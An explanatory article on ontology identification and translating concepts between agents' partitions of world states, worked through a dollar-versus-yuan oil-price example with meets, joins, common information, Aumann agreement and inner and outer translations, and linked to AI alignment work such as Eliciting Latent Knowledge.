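# Ontology identification: translating concepts between the ontologies of different agents

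## What is an agent's ontology, and why would it need translating?

An agent's ontology is the set of distinctions it uses to represent the world. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals based on some picture of its surroundings, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Two agents can divide up the same world differently. For example, a botanist tells sedges from grasses, where most walkers see only grass. Translating between ontologies means trying to find the concept in one agent's ontology that comes closest to a given concept in another's. Ontology identification is the related task of finding what in an agent's own representation corresponds to a concept specified in another ontology, usually a human one.

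Translation matters in practice when one agent has to carry out an instruction or pursue a goal that another agent has expressed in its own concepts. Between two people the mismatch is usually small, and they can point at things and ask questions. An AI system that learns its representation from data is a harder case, because nobody chose its concepts or has a list of them. A person who wants such a system to protect something, or to report truthfully on it, has to know whether and how the system represents that thing.

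### Other uses of the word

In philosophy, ontology is usually defined as "the study of what there is" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ontology and Information Systems*). A philosopher proposing an ontology is trying to name the fundamental constituents of reality, and can be right or wrong about them. An agent's ontology is not a claim about what fundamentally exists. A thermostat that distinguishes "below 19 degrees" from "19 degrees or above" has an ontology of two conditions. It would be odd to ask whether those conditions are what ultimately exists, but one can ask whether the distinction serves the thermostat's purpose and which of its owner's concepts the thermostat could respond to.

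Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" to mean a written vocabulary that engineers build for some domain, often with definitions that software can check. Gruber's *Ontology (Definition)* (2009) lists its typical building blocks as classes, attributes and relations. A vocabulary for pharmacy might contain the class *drug*, the attribute *dose* and the relation *interacts with*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two of the main reasons for building one are to keep a term's meaning from drifting as different programmers reuse it, and to let separate systems work together. Which concepts a vocabulary includes depends on its purpose. An application that warns of dangerous drug combinations may need few concepts from drug chemistry, while one that supports drug synthesis may have no concept of a drug interaction.

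Matching two such vocabularies is a long-established research field. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recounts that the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative has given researchers a common framework for testing their methods since 2004, and that these methods range from comparing the wording of labels to machine learning. The vocabularies are files in a standard format, so anyone can inspect both.

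Gruber also notes that a program that communicates in the terms of a shared ontology need not encode its knowledge in those terms. Its statements only have to be consistent with the agreed definitions. A lending program could use the word "solvent" correctly in every message and still sort borrowers internally into categories that the shared vocabulary has no terms for. For translation between agents, the program's ontology is this internal sorting rather than the shared vocabulary its engineers gave it.

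### Ontologies as partitions

The simplest mathematical model of an ontology starts with Ω (omega), the set of all world states. A world state is one way the world could be, complete in every detail that the model in use distinguishes. If the model concerns only the price of oil on a given day, each state is a price and doesn't include that day's weather.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge defines a partition of Ω as a collection of sets H₁, H₂, … that don't overlap (Hᵢ ∩ Hⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j) and whose union is Ω. Each set is called a cell. When a partition models an agent's ontology, the cells represent what the agent can register. If the true state is ω, the agent learns at most which cell ω lies in, so it can't tell apart two states in the same cell. The thermostat's partition has two cells, and 12 and 18 degrees fall in the same one.

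In this model, a concept is a union of cells, which is a set of states that the ontology can pick out exactly. Joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not" always yields another union of cells, so an agent cannot make finer distinctions by combining the concepts it has. An ontology with n cells has 2ⁿ concepts, because each cell is either in the concept or out of it. This count includes the empty concept, which never applies, and Ω, which always does. A set that contains only some of the states in a cell is not a concept for this agent, because applying it would require the agent to separate states that it does not separate.

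Some pairs of ontologies differ only in detail. Partition A refines partition B if every cell of A lies inside a cell of B, in which case A is called finer and B coarser. A thermostat with boundaries at 17 and 19 degrees has a partition that refines the two-cell one. Replacing the old device with this one preserves every old concept, because each old cell is a union of new ones. Switching back loses the concept "between 17 and 19 degrees", which covers only part of an old cell. For many pairs of partitions, neither refines the other.

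### The price of oil in dollars and in yuan

*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026), a paper on communication between agents who represent the world differently, gives an example of such a pair. Two agents discuss the price of a barrel of Brent crude oil on a given day. The first describes it in intervals of 10 US dollars and the second in intervals of 100 Chinese yuan, and the paper sets ¥100 equal to exactly $15. Each interval includes its lower bound but not its upper bound, so a price of exactly $70 belongs to "$70 to $80", not "$60 to $70".

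Suppose the price is at least $0 and less than $300. The dollar agent's partition then has 30 cells and the yuan agent's has 20. If prices are whole numbers of cents, Ω contains 30,000 states, with 1,000 in each dollar cell and 1,500 in each yuan cell.

Some concepts match exactly. "$60 to $90" is a union of three dollar cells, "¥400 to ¥600" is a union of two yuan cells, and both pick out the same prices. But "¥500 to ¥700" runs from $75 to $105, and these prices fall in the middle of the dollar cells "$70 to $80" and "$100 to $110". The dollar agent has no boundary at either price, so no statement in steps of $10, however long, picks out exactly that range.

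Translation can fail even if both agents know the exchange rate. ¥500 is $75, but the dollar agent's picture of the world does not distinguish prices just below $75 from prices just above it. Suppose the dollar agent hires the yuan agent as a broker, with an order to sell once the price reaches $100. That threshold lies inside the yuan cell "¥600 to ¥700", which covers $90 to $105. However careful or well-meaning the broker is, it cannot tell $95 from $102, so it will either sell at $95, which is too early, or fail to sell at $102.

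An ontology with more cells is not necessarily finer. The dollar agent has 30 cells and therefore 2³⁰ concepts (about 1.07 billion), while the yuan agent has 20 cells and 2²⁰ concepts (about 1.05 million). Yet the dollar agent has no concept for "¥500 to ¥700". Neither partition refines the other, because each of the 20 yuan cells has a dollar boundary inside it, and 10 of the 30 dollar cells have a yuan boundary inside them.

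The comparison also depends on a point of view that neither agent has. To see that "$60 to $90" and "¥400 to ¥600" coincide, one has to treat both as sets of the same underlying states, here prices in cents. Guerdjikova and colleagues call this an external perspective, and much of their paper works out when two agents' languages fit into a joint set of states at all. They also separate coarse awareness, where an agent misses a distinction between states, from restricted awareness, where an agent does not allow for some states. Oil prices briefly went below zero early in the Covid pandemic. An agent who thinks negative prices are impossible has restricted awareness, because it has no cell for them, not even one shared with low prices. Two partitions of one agreed Ω can represent only differences in coarse awareness.

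### Translation and identification

In the oil example, anyone can list the boundaries in both partitions, so the only problem is to translate between them by working out what corresponds to what. In an identification problem, one of the ontologies is inside an opaque system, and somebody has to find it before translating it.

Research on AI came to the first problem before the second. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that replaces its model of the environment with a better one. The agent's goal, which its programmers defined in terms of the old model, may then no longer be well defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His worked example uses two small models that he writes out in full, so his proposed remedy is a method of translation. He also briefly raised the second problem, noting that programmers who assign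 values to states by hand must understand the ontology. They will typically understand one they designed, but may not understand one the agent has learned from experience.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described the wider difficulty in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the former reference website Arbital. He considers an agent whose makers want it to produce as much diamond as possible, and distinguishes two reasons they might fail to specify that goal. With an unknown substrate, people may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. With an unknown representation, they may know exactly what diamond is but not where to find it in the agent's model. Only the unknown representation is strictly a problem of identification. Yudkowsky expects it to cause trouble sooner, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing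 diamonds well before it discovers new physics. After each such change, the programmers may have to search the model for diamond again.

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI system to answer questions from its own model of the world rather than by guessing what people would believe. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between that model and a human's, and called it closely related to ontology identification.

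The opaque system in such work is usually a neural network, a program that passes its input through successive layers of arithmetic. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for a given input, and it can contain thousands of numbers in a large network. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from these activations, such as whether a news report implies an oil price above $100.

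*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) still describes aligning human concepts with the representations AI systems learn as a central challenge for interpretable AI. The paper focuses on concepts missing from the human ontology, which can create relationships among the concepts people already have that the ontology cannot make consistent.

A small change to the oil example shows why identification is difficult. A sealed machine could replace the yuan agent and display one of 20 meaningless symbols, depending on which yuan cell the price falls in. An experimenter who can set the price to the cent and watch the display can recover the whole partition, because two prices share a cell exactly when they produce the same symbol. With a neural network, the experimenter loses most of these advantages. Activations are long lists of numbers that seldom repeat exactly, so someone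 has to decide which differences between them matter. The experimenter also usually can't set the state of the world directly, and can only supply texts or images that give evidence about it.

The experimenter's own ontology can also make the machine's symbols hard to interpret. If the experimenter can distinguish prices only in steps of $10, all prices between $70 and $80 look the same to them. Within that range, the machine displays one symbol below $75 and another from $75 up, so the change of symbol looks like noise.

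## What can two ontologies say exactly alike?

In the oil example, we can find the concepts that match exactly, such as "$60 to $90" and "¥400 to ¥600", by comparing two lists of boundaries. But the cells of an ontology need not be intervals. The general method comes from the mathematics of partitions and produces a third partition, the meet, from which we can read off every concept that both agents have.

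### The lattice of partitions

Refinement orders the partitions of a given Ω, with finer partitions higher. The order is only partial, because it does not rank pairs such as the dollar and yuan partitions.

A set of six states has 203 partitions. The partition at the top of the order puts each state in its own cell, which gives 2⁶ = 64 concepts. The partition at the bottom has Ω as its only cell, so an agent with that ontology has only two concepts, the empty one and Ω, and learns nothing by applying either. Mathematicians have known this structure since the 19th century, and Ellerman (2025), in *The Way from Rota to Quantum Mechanics*, names Richard Dedekind and Ernst Schröder among them.

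Any two partitions of Ω have a join and a meet. The join of A and B, written A ∨ B, is the coarsest partition that refines both. Its cells are the non-empty intersections of a cell of A with a cell of B. The meet, written A ∧ B, is the finest partition that both A and B refine. An order in which every pair of elements has a join and a meet is a lattice.

The names "join" and "meet" often cause confusion because reversing the order of the partitions swaps them. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, place finer partitions higher, as here, but point out that the set theory literature sometimes reverses the order. Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, also uses the reverse order, because Shi represents an agent by the pairs of states that the agent cannot tell apart. A finer ontology has fewer such pairs, so it comes lower, and the coarsest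 common refinement is the meet. The phrases "coarsest common refinement" and "finest common coarsening" each keep their meaning under either convention.

In the oil example, dollar boundaries fall at every multiple of $10 and yuan boundaries at every multiple of $15, so they coincide at every multiple of $30. The meet therefore has 10 cells, each $30 wide. Each of these cells contains three more boundaries, each belonging to only one agent (at $10, $15 and $20 in the lowest cell). These split it into four, so the join has 40 cells.

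The 10 cells of the meet yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 concepts that both agents have. That is one in 1,024 of the yuan agent's concepts, and about one in a million of the dollar agent's.

### Computing the meet

One way to compute the meet of A and B is to link any two states that share a cell in either partition. Two states are then in the same cell of the meet exactly when a chain of links leads from one to the other. The online post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* describes an equivalent procedure, which starts from the cells of both partitions and repeatedly merges those that overlap.

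Here is a small case with six states:

- A = {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}
- B = {1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, {6}

Partition A links 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Partition B links 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. Together the links form a chain, 1–2–3–4–5–6, so the meet has a single cell containing all six states. An agent with partition A has 8 concepts and an agent with partition B has 16, but they share only the empty concept and Ω. The join has six cells, one for each state. State 2, for example, is the only state that lies in both {1,2} and {2,3}.

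This result changes if the B agent learns one more distinction, between 2 and 3. The chain then breaks there, so the meet has the cells {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}, and both agents can express "1 or 2".

The procedure finds all the shared concepts. Suppose both agents can express a set S. If S contains a state, it also contains the rest of that state's cell in A, because the A agent cannot apply a concept to only part of a cell. The same is true of the state's cell in B. S therefore contains every state that a chain of links connects to one of its members, so it is a union of whole groups.

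Conversely, both agents can express any union of groups. The states in a cell of A are all linked to one another, so each cell of A lies inside a single group, and each group is a union of cells of A. Each group is also a union of cells of B for the same reason.

The groups are therefore the finest common coarsening of A and B. If A and B both refine some other partition, both agents can express each of its cells. Each of those cells is then a union of groups, so that partition is no finer than the groups.

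Two agents can make the same distinction without sharing a concept that expresses it, as the six-state example shows. Of the 15 pairs of states, the A agent can tell the states apart in 12, the B agent in 13, and both agents in 10. Both can tell state 1 from state 3, for instance, but every non-empty concept they share contains both states, so no shared concept separates them.

### How a small change can remove every shared concept

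The ten shared cells in the oil example depend on the exchange rate, which Guerdjikova and colleagues set at exactly $15 for ¥100. Suppose ¥100 is worth $15.01 instead. The yuan boundaries then fall at $15.01, $30.02, $45.03 and so on. A yuan boundary coincides with a dollar boundary only if a multiple of 1,501 cents equals a multiple of 1,000 cents. Because 1,501 and 1,000 have no common factor, this first happens at 1,501,000 cents, or $15,010, so the agents no longer share any boundary between $0 and $300.

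| Prices from $0 to $300 | ¥100 = $15 | ¥100 = $15.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the dollar partition | 30 | 30 |
| Cells in the yuan partition | 20 | 20 |
| Cells in the join | 40 | 49 |
| Cells in the meet | 10 | 1 |
| Concepts that both agents have | 1,024 | 2 |

The prices around $60 show how the cells merge. $59.99 and $60.00 lie in different dollar cells but share a yuan cell, which now ends at $60.03. $60.03 and $60.04 lie in different yuan cells but share the dollar cell "$60 to $70". The four prices from $60.00 to $60.03 therefore connect everything below $60 with everything above it.

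The agents no longer have any exact match apart from the two trivial concepts, but for most practical purposes hardly anything has changed. "¥400 to ¥600" now covers $60.04 to $90.06, so it differs from "$60 to $90" on only 10 of the 30,000 possible prices. A broker who treated the two as equal would almost never make a mistake. The dollar agent can also still approximate the yuan concept from inside and outside (its inner and outer translations).

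Between $0 and $300 there are nine narrow gaps like the one at $60, where the boundaries used to coincide. Together they contain 90 prices, or 0.3% of the states. If oil could never trade at those prices and they were left out of Ω, the meet would have ten cells again, and the agents would share 1,024 concepts instead of 2.

Exact matches are also unlikely to arise by chance. If the agents placed their 29 and 19 inner boundaries independently and at random, to the cent, the chance that even one coincided would be below 2%. When two agents share an exact concept, it is reasonable to look for a cause, such as a common convention or a range of states that never occurs.

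### Shannon's lattice of information

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied this kind of lattice to communication problems in which several sources of information are active at once, in a short note titled *The lattice theory of information* (1953). The note is little known, according to Riess's commentary in *Lattice Theory of Information*.

Shannon's entropy measures the amount of information in a source, in bits. Two sources can have the same entropy and still provide different information, as two unrelated coin tosses do. In the 1953 note Shannon therefore identified the information in a source with everything that one can compute from it. By this definition, a temperature reading in Celsius provides the same information as that temperature in Fahrenheit, because each can be computed from the other. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (2007) makes explicit that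 each of Shannon's "information elements" corresponds to exactly one partition of the set of possible outcomes.

The join of two sources is the pair of their outputs. The meet is the most informative quantity that one can compute from either source alone. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) notes that Shannon did not say how to construct the meet, and constructs it by the same grouping of linked values. The article covers only variables with finitely many values, because otherwise a practical computation may never finish tracing the groups.

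Suppose three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol, watch two coin tosses. Ann registers only how the first coin lands, Bob only how the second lands, and Carol only whether the coins match. Ann cannot separate heads-heads from heads-tails, or tails-heads from tails-tails, and Carol cannot separate heads-tails from tails-heads. Any concept that Ann and Carol can both express must therefore treat all four outcomes alike, so they have only the trivial concepts in common. The same reasoning applies to Bob and Carol.

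But Ann and Bob together can determine every outcome, so they can express Carol's concept "the coins match". *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses an equivalent example to show that Shannon's lattice is not distributive. In symbols, Carol ∧ (Ann ∨ Bob) is Carol's whole partition, while (Carol ∧ Ann) ∨ (Carol ∧ Bob) has a single cell. Someone who compared Carol's concept with Ann's and Bob's ontologies separately would wrongly conclude that Ann and Bob could not express it together.

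### Common information

Péter Gács and János Körner gave the meet a probabilistic form in 1973. Suppose one person observes a variable X and another observes a variable Y. Each computes a quantity from their own observation, using rules agreed in advance, and the two results must be equal with probability 1. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy such a quantity can have, where entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the quantity's possible values.

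The documentation of dit, a software library for information theory, works through a case in which X and Y each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Half the time, both variables are drawn from 0 and 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The rest of the time, both are 2 or both are 3, with equal probability. An observer who sees X = 2 knows that Y = 2, but one who sees X = 0 knows only that Y is 0 or 1. A quantity on which observers of X and Y are certain to agree therefore cannot separate 0 from 1. It has three values, "0 or 1", "2" and "3", with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

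The usual measure of how strongly two variables are related is their mutual information, I = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). In the dit example it is 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5 bits, the same as the common information. The two measures differ once values from different groups can occur together. If X = 1 occasionally occurs with Y = 2, and X = 2 with Y = 3, all the values are linked and the common information drops to zero, but the mutual information barely falls if these combinations are rare enough.

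The same thing happens in the oil example. Assume all 30,000 prices are equally likely. At $15 for ¥100, the common information of the dollar and yuan reports is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and their mutual information is about 3.99 bits. At $15.01, the mutual information is still about 3.97 bits, but the common information is zero.

Gács and Körner proved that rare mismatches remain a problem even over a long series of observations. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof of their result for long sequences of independent pairs (X, Y) that all follow the same distribution. If one person sees the X values and another sees the Y values, they can extract common information only if the table of joint probabilities is a block matrix. In such a table, the values of X and Y can be sorted into separate groups so that both variables always fall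 into corresponding groups. Those groups are the cells of the meet. Natural latents also require that a quantity can be read off from separate parts of the observations, but they have versions that tolerate small errors.

### Common knowledge and pooled knowledge

The meet also describes what two people can take for granted between them. The game theorist Robert Aumann used partitions to represent what each of two people knows on some occasion. One of Aumann's agents may understand the difference between two states without knowing which is actual, whereas an agent's ontology limits the distinctions it can make at all. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

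An event is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) showed that this infinite list of conditions is equivalent to a single one, that the event contains the whole cell of the meet in which the true state lies.

The six-state example shows how the list can fail at a late step. Suppose the true state is 1 and the event is "the state is not 6". The A agent knows that the state is 1 or 2, so it knows the event. It also knows that the B agent's cell is {1} or {2,3}, so it knows that the B agent knows the event. Each further step in "A knows that B knows that A knows…" adds one state to those under consideration. After four steps these are the states 1 to 5, and the event still holds in all of them. The fifth step adds state 6, where the event is false, so that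 step fails. Both agents know the event and much about each other's knowledge of it, but it is not common knowledge.

Pooling has the opposite effect. If both agents report their cells, the true state must lie in the intersection, and those intersections are the cells of the join. If the dollar agent reports "$70 to $80" and the yuan agent reports "¥500 to ¥600", a clerk who hears both can use the original rate to work out that the price is at least $75 and below $80. The clerk needs an ontology that includes both sets of boundaries. Neither agent has a concept for the range from $75 to $80, so neither could draw the conclusion without first learning a new distinction.

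Aumann's main theorem is that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. The proof uses the fact that a cell of the meet is a union of whole cells for each person. Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1 gives the event probability q₁ and person 2 gives it q₂. Then person 1 would give it q₁ in each of their cells inside the current cell of the meet. The event's probability within that meet cell is an average of these equal numbers, so it is also q₁. By the same argument it is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

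Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree. In an example of Aumann's, four states a, b, c and d are equally likely, and the true state is a. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is in {a,b} or {c,d}, and person 2 can tell only whether it is in {a,b,c} or {d}. Person 1 gives the event {a,d} probability 1/2, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. Person 2 cannot rule out state c, in which person 1 would think d possible and would not know whether person 2's figure was 1/3 or 1.

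Announcing the figures resolves the disagreement because each announcement refines the listener's partition. When person 2 says "1/3", person 1 learns that the state is not d. If the state were c, person 1 would now give the event probability 0. Person 1 says "1/2" instead, so person 2 rules out c and is left with {a,b}. Both now give the event probability 1/2.

People can also agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose Ann and Bob, from the coin example, want to know whether their coins match. Whatever Ann sees, she thinks the probability of a match is 1/2, and so does Bob. They agree from the start and learn nothing from announcing their probabilities, although they would have learned the answer by describing their coins to each other.

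### How much communication agreement takes

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies the resources needed to reach agreement through messages of this kind. In the model, N agents, both people and AI systems, have to agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D states. The agents begin with their own partitions and may have different priors. They broadcast numbers, such as their current expectation of an objective, and refine their partitions in response. They count as agreeing once any two agents' expectations of each objective are within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

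Nayebi proves that in some cases, however much computing power the agents have, any method of communication needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives and N is the number of agents. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision raises the bound more slowly, since reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Nayebi concludes that people who want AI systems to share their values need to settle on a short list of them.

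A stronger lower bound holds for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct a common prior in a specified way. The bound also requires that the meet of the agents' starting partitions be a single cell, with only one chain of links between any two states, as in the six-state example. In the worst case, the agents then need at least on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how much their priors initially differ.

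The number of states, D, now matters, and it can be very large. Twenty independent yes-or-no features give about a million states, and each additional one doubles the number.

Nayebi also shows that the agents can always reach agreement, in a number of messages that grows at most as MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). Each refinement adds at least one cell to an agent's partition, which can never have more than D cells, so N agents can make fewer than ND refinements in total. While they disagree, each new refinement takes at most on the order of N messages, which gives the N²D in the first term. The second term covers the messages they exchange once they have a common prior.

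These are growth rates with unspecified constants, so they can't be used to predict how many messages a particular group would need, and the lower bounds are for worst cases. The model also assumes that the agents know one another's partitions, but a researcher studying an opaque neural network doesn't know the network's partition. The model also lets every agent adopt any new distinction a message requires. A dollar agent that could do this would add a boundary at $75 if a message required one. But if its ontology were fixed at steps of $10, no number of messages would give it a concept for "¥500 to ¥700".

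## What happens to a concept that the other ontology cannot express?

The dollar agent has no concept for "¥500 to ¥700", but if it receives a report that the price is in that range, which is $75 to $105, it can infer that the price is at least $70 and below $110. And if it sees that the price is at least $80 and below $100, it can be sure that "¥500 to ¥700" is true. How much of a concept can be translated depends on how the two partitions are related.

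A listener whose partition is finer than the speaker's loses nothing. For example, an agent that describes prices in steps of $5 has a boundary at every multiple of $15, so it can express every yuan concept. A listener with a coarser partition loses distinctions. An agent that uses steps of $30 merges the yuan cells in pairs, although the yuan agent can express everything this listener says. When neither partition is finer than the other, each agent loses some distinctions when it listens. The yuan agent has no exact counterpart for "$70 to $80" because its boundary at ¥500 ($75) falls inside that range.

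Here is what three listeners can make of "¥500 to ¥700" if all prices from $0 to $300 are equally likely:

| Listener's steps | Compared with the yuan partition | Prices certainly in the range | Prices possibly in the range | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | finer | $75 to $105 | $75 to $105 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| $10 | cuts across | $80 to $100 | $70 to $110 | 0.067 and 0.133 |
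| $30 | coarser | none | $60 to $120 | 0 and 0.20 |

### Inner and outer translation

The inner translation of a speaker's concept is the largest set the listener can express that lies inside the concept, and the outer translation is the smallest that contains it. For partitions, the inner translation T⁻(E) of a concept E is the union of all the listener's cells that lie wholly inside E, and the outer translation T⁺(E) is the union of all the listener's cells that overlap E. A translation is exact when the two are equal.

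Guerdjikova and colleagues compare the inner and outer translations to hyponyms and hypernyms in linguistics. "Dog" is a hyponym of "animal" because it names a special case, and "animal" is its hypernym. The inner translation is the most general hyponym that the listener's language has for the concept, and the outer translation is the most specific hypernym.

Which one to use depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose the yuan agent asks the dollar agent to sell oil when the price is "¥500 to ¥700". If selling outside the range would be a disaster, the dollar agent should sell only from $80 to $100. If missing a chance to sell would be worse, it should sell from $70 to $110.

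The two translations also bound the concept's probability. "¥500 to ¥700" covers $30 of the $300 range, so its probability is 0.10. The dollar agent assigns probabilities only to its own concepts, so it can work out only that this probability lies between 20/300 and 40/300. Decision theorists call it "ambiguity" when a person has a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single one. A gap in vocabulary can therefore produce ambiguity even when the dollar agent has a definite probability for everything it can describe.

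Because these bounds cover the worst case, they can make a near-perfect match look poor. At the altered exchange rate of $15.01 for ¥100, "¥400 to ¥600" covers $60.04 to $90.06. Its inner translation is "$70 to $90", because the cell "$60 to $70" includes four prices outside the range. Its outer translation is "$60 to $100", because the range includes six prices from the cell "$90 to $100". The outer translation is therefore twice as wide as the inner one. "$60 to $90" is almost identical to the yuan concept, but it neither fits entirely inside the yuan range nor covers all of it.

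### Three conditions on a good translation

So far, an outside observer has compared the two agents' concepts as sets of the same prices. Guerdjikova and colleagues start without a shared set of states. They describe each agent by its language, a set of statements it can combine with "not", "and" and "or", and by the statements it believes. These beliefs determine which statements imply which others for that agent. A translation consists of four operators, an inner and an outer one in each direction.

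Let E be a statement in one language and F a statement in the other. In the formulas below, ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" (it does not stand for the meet here), and ⊤ is a statement that the speaker of E regards as always true. The paper calls a translation consistent if it meets three conditions in both directions:

- Galois: F ⇒ T⁻(E) if and only if T⁺(F) ⇒ E.
- Approximation: T⁻(E) ⇒ T⁺(E).
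- Restricted duality: T⁻(¬E) = ¬T⁺(E) ∧ T⁻(⊤), whenever T⁺(E) is defined.

The Galois condition requires the inner translation in one direction to fit the outer translation in the other as closely as possible. Let E be "¥500 to ¥700" and F be "$80 to $90". F implies the inner translation of E, "$80 to $100". The outer translation of F, "¥500 to ¥600", implies E, so the two sides of the condition agree. A looser translation of F, such as "¥400 to ¥600", would still cover every price from $80 to $90, but it would not imply E, so the condition would fail. Each side compares statements within a single language, so the condition can be checked without an external view of the prices.

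The approximation condition requires only that whatever is certainly in the concept is also possibly in it. Restricted duality covers negation, and when both agents allow for the same possibilities, its last term drops out, leaving T⁻(¬E) = ¬T⁺(E). For the dollar agent, a price is then certainly outside "¥500 to ¥700" exactly when it is not possibly inside, which means it is below $70 or at least $110.

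### Why sentences do not translate word by word

Both translations preserve implication. If one yuan statement implies another, its inner translation implies the other's inner translation, and the same holds for their outer translations. But Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that only the inner translation is sure to preserve "and", and only the outer translation is sure to preserve "or".

Translating each side of an "or" separately can lose prices that the whole statement covers. For example, "¥400 to ¥500" covers $60 to $75, so its inner translation is "$60 to $70". "¥500 to ¥600" covers $75 to $90, so its inner translation is "$80 to $90". Joining these translations with "or" leaves out the prices between $70 and $80, even though the dollar agent can express the whole statement exactly as "$60 to $90".

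The outer translations of the same two statements are "$60 to $80" and "$70 to $90". These overlap between $70 and $80, so a listener who heard only the outer translations could accept both, although the original statements contradict each other. It is generally safer to combine statements in the speaker's language before translating the result.

### When both languages describe the same states

The oil example assumed an external perspective, which is the subject of the main theorem in Guerdjikova and colleagues' paper. The theorem says that a consistent translation between two languages exists exactly when there is a joint state space, a single set of states in which the statements of both languages pick out sets. The operators then give the inner and outer approximations of those sets. The theorem assumes that each language can combine any collection of its statements, even an infinite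 one, with "and" or "or". This is always true of languages with finitely many cells.

If both agents' statements already correspond to subsets of the same set of states, the inner and outer approximations satisfy all three conditions.

For the other direction, the proof uses the translation to define implication across languages. A yuan statement implies a dollar statement if the yuan statement's outer translation implies it. The proof then builds each joint state from a maximal consistent collection of statements. In the oil example, each joint state pairs a dollar cell with a yuan cell that can hold at the same time, such as "$70 to $80" with "¥500 to ¥600". The 40 such pairs correspond to the 40 cells of the join. The construction needs no prices in cents, because neither agent can make distinctions that fine.

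The theorem rules out inconsistent translations. Suppose, for example, that a phrase book gives "¥400 to ¥500" as the outer translation of "$70 to $80", and "$70 to $90" as the inner translation of "¥500 to ¥600". The first entry implies that every price from $70 to $80 is below ¥500, but the second implies that every such price is at least ¥500. No set of states can make both entries correct unless "$70 to $80" is impossible, and the dollar agent thinks it is possible.

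But a consistent translation can still be wrong. A phrase book could reverse the yuan scale, matching "¥0 to ¥100" to the top $15 of the range and continuing the same pattern for every other entry. It would meet all three conditions and be correct in some joint state space, but it would mislead anyone who used it to trade oil. Finding the right translation takes evidence about when each agent applies its concepts, as well as a check that the entries are consistent.

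### Common languages, joint languages and round trips

The statements that have an exact translation form the common language. In the oil example, these are the 1,024 concepts built from the ten cells of the meet. The joint language can express every statement either agent can make and every combination of those statements. With 40 cells, it has 2⁴⁰ concepts, or about 1.1 trillion. Guerdjikova and colleagues point out that, in general, neither agent alone can understand the joint language.

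One way to find the common language is to translate each concept into the other ontology and back, and keep those that return unchanged. This works if both translations are outer or both are inner, because any concept that returns unchanged then has an exact translation. If one is outer and the other inner, a concept can return unchanged without having an exact translation.

The paper's counterexample has one agent with two cells and another with three. Suppose, for example, that a thermostat distinguishes "below 19 degrees" from "19 or above", while its owner divides temperatures into cold (below 15), mild (15 up to 25) and hot (25 or above). The inner translation of "19 or above" is "hot", and its outer translation is "mild or hot". In the thermostat's ontology, the smallest concept that contains "hot" is "19 or above", and the largest one inside "mild or hot" is also "19 or above". Translating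 back therefore recovers the original concept in both cases, even though the owner has no boundary at 19 degrees.

Using the same kind of translation in both directions exposes the problem. The outer translation of "mild or hot" is every temperature, and the inner translation of "hot" is none. Similarly, the outer translation of "¥500 to ¥700" is "$70 to $110", whose outer translation back into yuan is "¥400 to ¥800", which is $60 wide instead of $30. Using the inner translation first, "$80 to $100", and then the outer translation back into yuan recovers "¥500 to ¥700".

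### Possibilities that one agent lacks

All these examples involve only coarse awareness. A listener with restricted awareness may have no outer translation at all.

Suppose the yuan agent allows for negative oil prices and the dollar agent does not. The yuan agent's statement "below ¥200" then covers every price below $30, including negative ones. Its inner translation is "below $30", which to the dollar agent means from $0 up to $30. It has no outer translation, because no dollar statement covers a price of −$5. Even "the price is $0 or more", which the dollar agent believes to be certain, excludes that price. Guerdjikova and colleagues mark the missing translation with the symbol \*, which stands for everything the listener (here, the dollar agent) is aware of and possibly more. The listener cannot negate \* or divide it into parts beyond those the listener can already describe.

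Negation now also changes its meaning between languages, which is why restricted duality needs its last term. The dollar agent's "$30 or more" matches the yuan agent's "¥200 or more" exactly. But the dollar agent's "not $30 or more" means a price from $0 up to $30, while the yuan agent's "not ¥200 or more" also includes negative prices. The inner translation of the dollar agent's negation is therefore "not ¥200 or more, and at least ¥0". The second part comes from T⁻(⊤), the yuan translation of everything the dollar agent regards as possible.

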